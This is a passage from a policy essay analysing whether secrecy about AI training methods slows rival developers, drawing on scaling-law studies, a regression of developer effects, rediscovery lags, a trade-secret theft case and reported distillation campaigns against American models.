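Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It was 7.9× at a fairly high loss and 29× at a lower one, and the curves imply about 77× at the compute developers used in 2017. An early transformer, without the newer components in the table, had an exponent of 0.089, so those components made little difference to the slope.

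The second scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between the size of the model and the amount of data. OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published guidance in 2020 implying that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule. It gives about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 7× at 10^23 and 46× at 10^25, so a very small developer gained almost nothing from the discovery.

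They estimated a total gain of 3,360× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed 352×, the Chinchilla rule 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, progress over the same decade may have been only about 20×, less than the improvement in hardware.

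### How far to trust the extrapolation

The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most about 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Epoch AI points out that the results for large models depend on extending the curves across five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract is still on the conference's website, gave 6,930×, about twice the current figure.

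The 88% share is more robust than the total because the two changes accounted for most of the progress in every version the team tried. But the share covers only the progress they reconstructed, which excludes gains from better data. They also tuned the LSTMs less thoroughly than the field has tuned transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

Even so, the main result is plausible. The transformer's advantage grew with scale within the range they tested, where no extrapolation was needed.

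### Whether newer methods depend on scale

Nobody can now withhold the transformer or the Chinchilla rule, so the value of secrecy depends on whether the methods developers are still inventing work the same way. That seems to vary with the type of method.

The efficiency gain from sparse designs grows with scale, but smaller developers also benefit. Tian and colleagues predicted a gain of more than 7× over a dense model at 10^22 FLOP. Their formula gives a gain of more than 4× at a hundredth of that compute.

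Some methods seem to help less as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues instead that the gains persist if developers follow the right rules for changing settings such as the learning rate as the model grows. If that is correct, a follower who copies an optimiser without those rules will lose much of its benefit in larger runs. Hiding the rules would then be more useful than hiding the optimiser, but mainly against laboratories that train large models.

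Data filtering may also help small developers most. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study which found that filtering improved small training runs, but that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. These filtering methods are mostly public already.

Limited evidence suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning helps small models less than large ones. A model learns little from reinforcement learning when every attempt at a task fails, so a very small model may gain nothing from it. Forethought also notes that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks it likely that these methods depend strongly on scale. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, which is an important gap because this kind of training has driven much of the recent progress.

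### What scale-dependence means for secrecy

A method that saves compute only in very large runs is useless to a group that can't afford such runs, so keeping it secret from that group achieves nothing. Cheaper hardware will change this only slowly. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4× a year, a group with a fixed budget needs nearly 14 years to increase its compute a hundredfold.

But "large" must mean large by current standards. A training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs around $18,000 today, and at that scale the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together gave a gain of about 1,300×. The small group in the example above has nearly 80 times that much compute, so it gets most of the benefit of every scale-dependent method discovered so far. It would miss only new methods that start to help above about 10^24 FLOP.

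A laboratory may also have little compute compared with the leaders but plenty in absolute terms. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million hours on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That makes DeepSeek compute-poor by the definition used here. Yet Josephson judged that the methods that helped it most, such as its sparse design, work best at scale, so a tenth of the leader's compute was evidently enough to benefit from them.

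Most efficiency methods would probably help Chinese laboratories, but small groups would probably benefit only from those that work in small training runs. This makes secrecy difficult, because the methods worth hiding from small groups can be tested on a small budget and are therefore the easiest for outsiders to find. Methods that help only at scale are harder to find without a lot of compute, but the large laboratories that could use them have the means to look. Forethought adds that such methods become more obvious as training runs grow. Even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by so much that no large laboratory could overlook it.

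Scale-dependence is more favorable to limits on compute itself, because an enforced cap on the size of training runs might lose its effect more slowly than the historical rates suggest. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach results, Forethought calculates that if developers had never trained with more than 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155× between 2017 and 2025, or about 1.9× a year, instead of 21,400×. Almost all of the 155× came from the switch to transformers. The calculation doesn't apply to an actor who is still free to scale up to the cap, since that actor can pick up the scale-dependent gains while scaling.

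### The meek-models argument

A group at MIT has argued that cheap models will eventually catch up with expensive ones anyway. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6× a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 per model. Both start with $1,000. Hardware improves 1.4× a year and methods improve 2.8× a year, for both of them. The difference in loss after t years is then

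ΔL = A·[(2.8 × 1.4)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A·[(2.8 × 1.4 × 3.6)^t · C₀]^(−α)

where C₀ is the starting compute of 10^20 FLOP, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. Each term is a developer's avoidable loss, which starts at 0.85 and shrinks toward zero. The leader gets close to zero first and then has little left to gain, while the meek developer keeps improving. The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes.

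The assumption that both developers share the same methods is the one that secrecy would break. The size of its effect can be seen by running the equation again with a meek developer who benefits only from better hardware:

| Years | Leader's budget | Loss gap, shared methods | Loss gap, hardware gains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 0.39 |

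After ten years, the leader is spending 340,000 times as much. If methods are shared, its lead has by then shrunk to less than half its peak. If they are kept completely secret, its lead is more than five times as large as with sharing and has barely begun to shrink. Complete secrecy is unrealistic, since outsiders already have many public methods and keep adding to them, so the true effect would lie somewhere between the two columns. But the comparison shows that the meek-models result depends heavily on methods spreading, so it is more an argument about what happens without secrecy than an argument that secrecy would fail.

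The argument also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak instead of three. And the equation describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether it applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn things that aren't in that text. Their check against real models was inconclusive. Among models that cost about the same to run, the gap with the best models had narrowed, but when they used parameter count as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

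A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in ability. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. A model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps, ten times as long, though its accuracy on each step is only 0.9 percentage points higher.

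*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, generalizes this point. It proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, the gap between the leader and a developer with little compute always closes eventually. If the measure has no limit, as with the length of task a model can complete, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than log log C). Otherwise the leader keeps an advantage permanently. Chess programs show both patterns, since the best engines keep improving but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

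Many dangerous capabilities have a threshold past which further improvement may add little to the harm, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls delay a restricted actor from reaching such a threshold but can't stop it permanently, provided its hardware and methods keep improving exponentially, even at a slower rate than the leader's. Partial secrecy about methods would have the same limitation. Other dangers have no obvious ceiling, such as the number of targets a cyberattack can hit, or depend on the opponent, such as how well an attack adapts to active defenders. For these dangers, a lasting lead for the defender may be worth protecting.

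These results concern the long run. According to the paper, frontier models may pull further ahead before the gap closes, and this period could be long. Secrecy is likely to offer a delay of at most a year or two, which could easily fall entirely within that period.

### Whether better methods can replace compute

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), an essay on competition with China, describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If this is right, efficiency gains cannot make up for a lack of compute. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, because it was arguing for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

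"Multiplier" is accurate and fits the definition of effective compute, but it also implies that a developer can substitute a larger multiplier for some of its compute. If current sparse designs save 3× to 7×, a developer that adopts one can reach a given capability with a third to a seventh of the chips. But better methods can't close the gap with a leader who uses them too. Anthropic's claim is therefore right about catching a leader whose methods are at least as good, but wrong about reaching a fixed level of capability.

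The same essay cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If training runs differed by the same factor and both sides had equally good methods, Chinese laboratories would take about 12 months to reach the current American level with efficiency gains of 10× a year, or 26 months with gains of 3× a year. Anthropic hopes that tighter chip controls, together with action against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. On these figures, a compute gap of that size could produce such a lead even if American developers published all their efficiency methods.

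## How much of the know-how is proprietary

Keeping methods secret can hold rivals back only if the leading developers know useful things that others don't, which is the first half of the third premise in the case for secrecy. Whether they do is hard to test, because outsiders can't measure a method they have never seen. The best available evidence is a statistical comparison of how much performance different companies get from the same compute, and its results are less clear than they first appear.

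### What a developer can keep secret

The simplest secret is a single trick. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), Amodei said that some of Anthropic's secrets were like "a one line equation" and others were more complicated. In March 2025 he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. The figure is plausible, since a change that halves the cost of a $200 million training run saves $100 million. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, that a model and its training data should grow about equally, is a trick of this kind, and anyone who has heard it can use it.

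A tuned recipe is a long list of choices that work together. In Nvidia's recipe for 4-bit training, for example, leaving out any one of several steps made the loss worse. The settings for a large training run are too many for most people to memorise, but they fit in a small file.

Developers also learn what fails, but papers mostly report successes, and a company can publish its final recipe without disclosing its failed experiments. These negative results are most useful to an actor with little compute, because experiments use compute. Suppose a leading laboratory has tried ten promising ideas and none worked. If each test takes 10^24 FLOP, a follower who doesn't know this will spend about $14 million testing them all, at the rental price assumed earlier.

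The hardest know-how to copy is tacit engineering skill, such as knowing why a training run on thousands of chips is going wrong and what to try next. DeepSeek's engineers stopped sudden jumps in V4's training loss with two fixes they did not fully understand. A rival can copy the fixes from the paper, but the judgement that led to them mostly stays with the engineers.

### How developers guard it

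Leading laboratories used to publish most of their methods, but had stopped by 2024, according to *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Google DeepMind has since imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher there could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, the first of which its parent company published. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

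*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Changes in the indicators and the set of companies probably explain part of the drop, but most companies that appeared in both years also scored lower. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Even DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release their models' weights, averaged 30.

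Internally, companies protect their methods mainly by limiting which employees know them. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic called its efficiency methods "compute multipliers" and shared each one only with the employees who needed it, so very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. Anthropic had introduced this practice only a few months earlier, when it had about 150 employees.

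OpenAI adopted a similar system, which it calls "tenting". While the o1 reasoning model was in development, employees could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that tenting separated code and data as well as conversations.

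Contracts add some protection when people leave. Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that some DeepMind staff in the UK can't join a competitor for up to a year, during which Google keeps paying them. Former employees described six months as common.

By October 2026, developers were also worried about leaks through outside safety evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because findings might reveal trade secrets. They also feared that evaluators working inside one company could carry its methods to another. Proposed remedies included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. One of Reuters' sources said that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's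 risks can overlap with what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property.

All this is good evidence that developers believe they have methods to protect, but weaker evidence that their rivals don't have the same methods. A company that hides a method usually can't tell whether someone else has already found it. DeepSeek, for example, had independently found some of the methods that American companies were keeping secret.

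### Whether secrets are worth more than chips

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made the boldest claim about the value of these secrets. It predicted that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster" and that protecting them was more important than chip export controls. The prediction assumes that American laboratories would be years ahead if their methods did not leak and that efficiency improves about 3× a year. At that rate, a 10× advantage is a lead of about two years, and a 100× advantage about four.

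Aschenbrenner thought such a lead was defensible. Perhaps a few dozen people at a laboratory need the key details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea, and a company can vet and monitor a few dozen people. Quantitative trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

The argument also depended on rivals being able to get the important methods only from the leading laboratories. Aschenbrenner's claim that almost all frontier progress in algorithms happened there, and that academia was "surprisingly irrelevant", now looks too strong. Within seven months of his essay, DeepSeek had published a way to train a very large model in 8 bits. Nvidia later published one for 4 bits, and the public datasets that gave a 12× efficiency gain came partly from universities and non-profits. The leading laboratories may still have a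 large lead in unpublished methods, but outsiders didn't need a leak to make substantial progress.

The view that these secrets matter to national security has spread nonetheless. In 2025, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET who had served on OpenAI's board told a House subcommittee that the US government had a critical interest in protecting the secrets and an equally critical interest in monitoring what the companies were building.

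### The "secret sauce" regression

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from its developer's private advantages. They collected scores on the MMLU-Pro test for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

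Here y is a model's score, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. The equation divides differences between models into four components:

- **Compute**, β·log₁₀ C. The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.
- **Shared progress**, δ. This depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, and covers improvements that reached the whole field.
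- **Developer effects**, ν. Each of ten major developers gets one number for all its models, measured against small developers. This is the "secret sauce".
- **Model effects**, ε. These are whatever remains, such as fine-tuning choices or luck.

Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives a compute factor, which is how many times more compute would improve the score equally. For shared progress between the first period and the last, the factor is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5×. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly gain is roughly 3.5×, near the low end of the estimates discussed earlier. The factor for the middle period is already 7.8×, probably because three periods are too coarse to track shared progress, rather than because it stopped after the middle period.

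Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, developer effects about 14% and shared progress about 7%. Model effects explained the remaining 47%. Among the major developers alone, developer effects explained a larger share in some samples, up to 34%.

The developer effects imply these compute factors:

| Developer | Factor relative to small developers | Statistically significant |
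|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
| xAI | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | Yes |
| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | No |

### What the developer effects capture

DeepSeek is known for efficient training, so it would be surprising if it were the least efficient major developer. The result probably comes from how the study counted compute. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the rule of thumb applied to all 671 billion of the model's parameters. But V3 is a sparse model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With active parameters and V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times lower. The higher figure is impossible, because V3's 2.8 million chip-hours could not supply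 a third of it even at the chips' full 8-bit speed.

Counting total parameters treats sparsity as extra compute, even though it is one of the main ways to save compute. If the study overstated the compute of every DeepSeek model by 18×, the company's factor would be about 40× instead of 2.3×. DeepSeek's earliest models were dense, so the true value is probably in between.

Microsoft's high score has a different cause. Its best-known models from this period belong to the Phi family, small models trained largely on carefully filtered web pages and text generated by larger models. Mertens and colleagues define secret sauce to include good datasets and teacher models, so Microsoft's 60.5× partly reflects compute used to train the teachers, which Phi's compute figures leave out. This kind of method helps a rival only if the rival also has a strong model to use as a teacher.

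The study provides very little information about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose secrets are the most relevant to the argument. These companies don't publish the size of their models or training sets, so the study relied on outside guesses. If β is treated as known, the standard error for OpenAI implies a 95% interval from about 0.2× to 550×. If the guesses overstate compute, as the V3 figure does, the companies are more efficient than the table suggests.

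Differences within companies were also large. After accounting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile from the same developer. That is hard to explain if each company applies the same secret methods to all its models. Some models may specialise in other skills, and a company's methods may improve over time, which a single fixed number per developer can't capture.

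Part of the spread may also be an artefact of the log-odds scale, which magnifies small differences between weak models. Raising an adjusted score from 2% to 4% counts as an 8× gain in efficiency, whereas raising it from 50% to 52% counts as less than 1.3×. A few lucky answers from a small model barely better than guessing can therefore look like a large technical advantage.

### Compute at the frontier

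The study's main conclusion is that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the top score in the first period, at 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last, at 84.6%. Between these two models, the log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. In the regression, more compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while model effects subtracted 1.3.

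That calculation depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 FLOP to train. At the speed assumed earlier, that would have taken 100,000 H100s about three years, so the estimate is almost certainly far too high. Mertens and colleagues recognised that such estimates were uncertain and repeated the analysis without them. But this made DeepSeek-V3 the top model in the last period, and they had overstated its compute too.

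Correcting V3's compute figure changes the result considerably. V3 scored 73.2%, a rise in log-odds of about 1.8 over Llama 2 70B. In the study, compute accounts for 1.5 of that rise. If only active parameters are counted, V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which accounts for roughly 0.5. This calculation is rough because correcting all the sparse models would also change β, but it suggests that better methods and data explain more of the progress at the frontier than the headline figure implies. DeepSeek published many of V3's methods, though, so the correction is not evidence of a large proprietary advantage.

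The results may also be out of date. The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models because the researchers had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models, compute became less important at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. A second benchmark, of difficult mathematics problems, gave broadly similar results, but shared progress rose to 11× and the spread within companies to 186×. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning for reasoning and mathematics, where their methods may differ more.

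### Below the frontier

Proprietary methods seem to matter most for reaching a capability that other models already have. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 needed 10^23.1 FLOP, while Nvidia's later Minitron 4B needed 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Nvidia's developer effect was about ten times Google's, and shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5, so the two were about equally important.

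Selection partly explains this contrast with the frontier. The best model at any time tends to be one trained with a lot of compute, while the smallest model to reach a fixed score is efficient by definition. The regression gives each developer a single factor for all sizes, so it doesn't establish that a secret method multiplies compute by more in small runs. But the small-model case is the relevant one for a compute-poor actor, who is trying to reach a known capability with as little compute as possible. A 10× method can let that actor reach a dangerous capability now instead of waiting years for cheaper hardware.

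Minitron is also a poor example of a secret, because Nvidia published the procedure in 2024. Nvidia removed parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and trained the remainder to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only that retraining. Training the original took nearly 300 times as much, more than Flan-UL2 needed. The saving therefore requires already having a suitable larger model, which can be one downloaded from the internet, but it doesn't require knowing anything Nvidia kept private.

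The study also reports an 8,000-fold reduction when small developers are included, but this even larger figure deserves more scepticism. It implies a training run of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost around $22. Leaving a teacher model's compute out of the total, or training on text that resembles the test, could explain such a low figure more easily than a new training method could.

Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save far less compute in small runs, so a small group may gain less from a frontier developer's methods than the developer does. Nearly all the evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic comes from large models, so their efficiency factors may not apply to a group with a few hundred chips.

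Taken at face value, OpenAI's 10× advantage over small developers equals a year of progress at 10× a year, and its 1.5× advantage over Alibaba equals about two months. OpenAI's figure is too uncertain to rely heavily on either number, but it is plausible that OpenAI leads small developers by more than it leads Alibaba. Alibaba's experienced researchers can find many methods themselves, and Alibaba, like other developers, can also learn from stronger models' outputs. A small group has more to learn from the leaders, though much of that is already published.

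## How long a method stays secret, and what delay that buys

A developer's lead in methods lasts only until rivals catch up, and the second half of premise 3 is that this takes a long time. The relevant measure is the lag between a developer's first use of a method and a given rival's use of it. In the two best-documented cases, rivals caught up, or nearly did, within four to seven months of the developer's announcement. Distillation can be even faster, because it gives a rival much of a model's ability without the method that produced it.

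### Rediscovery

Research goes faster when people know that a problem has a solution. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. A laboratory that sees a rival succeed can assign many people to the problem without worrying that it's impossible.

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It did not disclose the algorithm, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much, so DeepSeek apparently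 didn't need as much computing power as OpenAI to produce a similar model.

Four months understates the lag, because OpenAI must have had a working version of o1 for some time before announcing it, when rivals had much less reason to look for the method. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a strong laboratory needed little more than the news that the approach worked to reproduce it.

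R1 may not be purely a rediscovery. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning from its models, according to a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. But DeepSeek also published a training method that works, so it had the know-how even if it took OpenAI's data.

The other well-documented case is DeepMind's protein-structure program, AlphaFold 2. About seven months after DeepMind showed its results in late 2020, a small academic team published a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the detailed architecture, loss functions or other training techniques. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Training it took four weeks on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips, which even a small group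 could afford. Some of DeepMind's advantage therefore lasted the seven months, and it ended only because DeepMind published the details on the same day that RoseTTAFold was published.

Both cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they usually are. OpenAI and DeepMind had each advertised a dramatic new capability, so rivals knew there was something to find. A method that cuts the cost of a training run by a fifth changes nothing users can see, so rivals get no such signal. They can still find a method without one, as DeepSeek has done. Lists of known cases also leave out secrets that are still being kept.

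A released product reveals a few facts about how its developer made it. For example, Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. A rival can learn from this roughly how small a good model can be, but not how to train one.

### Staff moves and talk

Researchers also carry methods between companies by changing jobs or talking to friends. The evidence on how long this takes is mostly anecdotal. Epoch AI mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral, a French company with far less computing power, but notes that people also move the other way.

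Staff movement may well favour the leading laboratories over Chinese ones. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one even after adjusting for living costs. Knowledge probably spreads fastest among the companies clustered around San Francisco, which already have the most chips.

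Contracts that make departing employees wait before starting a new job may not help much when others rediscover a method quickly. If a researcher had left OpenAI the day it announced o1 and had to wait six months, as some DeepMind staff do, DeepSeek would have published R1 before the wait ended.

A developer that learns about a method still has to train a model that uses it. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release might need three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. But a follower can sometimes skip the long run by building on a model it has already trained, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 on V3.

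### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, and a network card that moves data between machines. They also described the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

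This material would help a laboratory design hardware and keep its chips in use. The list doesn't include model designs, training data or methods that reduce the number of operations in a training run. The theft is therefore better evidence of how well a company can guard large technical files than of how well it can guard training methods that fit in a few lines.

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to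 one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case provides no estimate of the lag, because the companies involved were start-ups and there is no known date when a rival had a working copy of Google's system. It does show that an employee could copy secrets for almost a year. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A competent intelligence service would presumably do better, and if it succeeded there might never be a trial.

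### Distillation

DeepSeek demonstrated with its own R1 how much one model can learn from another's outputs. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens in all, and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, on MATH, a set of easier competition problems, and on the science test GPQA:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
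|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1. The smallest did well only on the easiest test, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

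Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model for one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $1,100 at the rental price and speed assumed earlier. But Alibaba had already trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest student, almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate for R1 itself. So the experiment shows that a follower can cheaply add reasoning to an existing model that anyone can download, but not that distillation gives the same ability for a tiny fraction of the total compute.

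Epoch AI estimates how much compute distillation saves by calculating how much pre-training an undistilled model would need to get the same score. It would need several times as much on GPQA and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. A saving that varies this much between tests is a poor guide to general ability. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept all the same skills.

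In its April 2026 assessment, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It is more sceptical that copying methods helps followers catch up, partly because the leaders copy too. If distillation shrinks the gap threefold, 3.3× remains. With methods improving 10× a year, a follower would need about six months to make that up, compared with a year for the full gap.

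This is a weak guess, as Epoch AI says, but it fits the other evidence fairly well. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead over the best Chinese models at "at least several months". A tenfold gap in compute would suggest a longer lead unless Chinese laboratories were making up some of it in other ways. These include distillation, renting chips abroad and developing better methods.

Distillation is a limited substitute for the method because it is a poor way to surpass the model being distilled. Epoch AI also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a laboratory to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes chips and a good supply of tasks.

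A developer can also keep its best model away from the public. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners. Restricting a model this way probably protects against distillation better than hiding the method that produced it, but not completely. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos.

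### The accusations of 2026

U.S. companies and government agencies say Chinese laboratories have been distilling American models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic published larger numbers and named more companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

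| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

The number of tokens gives a better idea of how useful these exchanges might be. Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put DeepSeek's alleged total in February at 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Distillation on that scale seems unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress. At the same rate, the alleged 12.1 million exchanges would come to about 121 billion tokens in two weeks, roughly 80 times as many.

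When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Data collection can therefore start almost as soon as a model is public, and most of the remaining lag comes from gathering enough answers and training on them.

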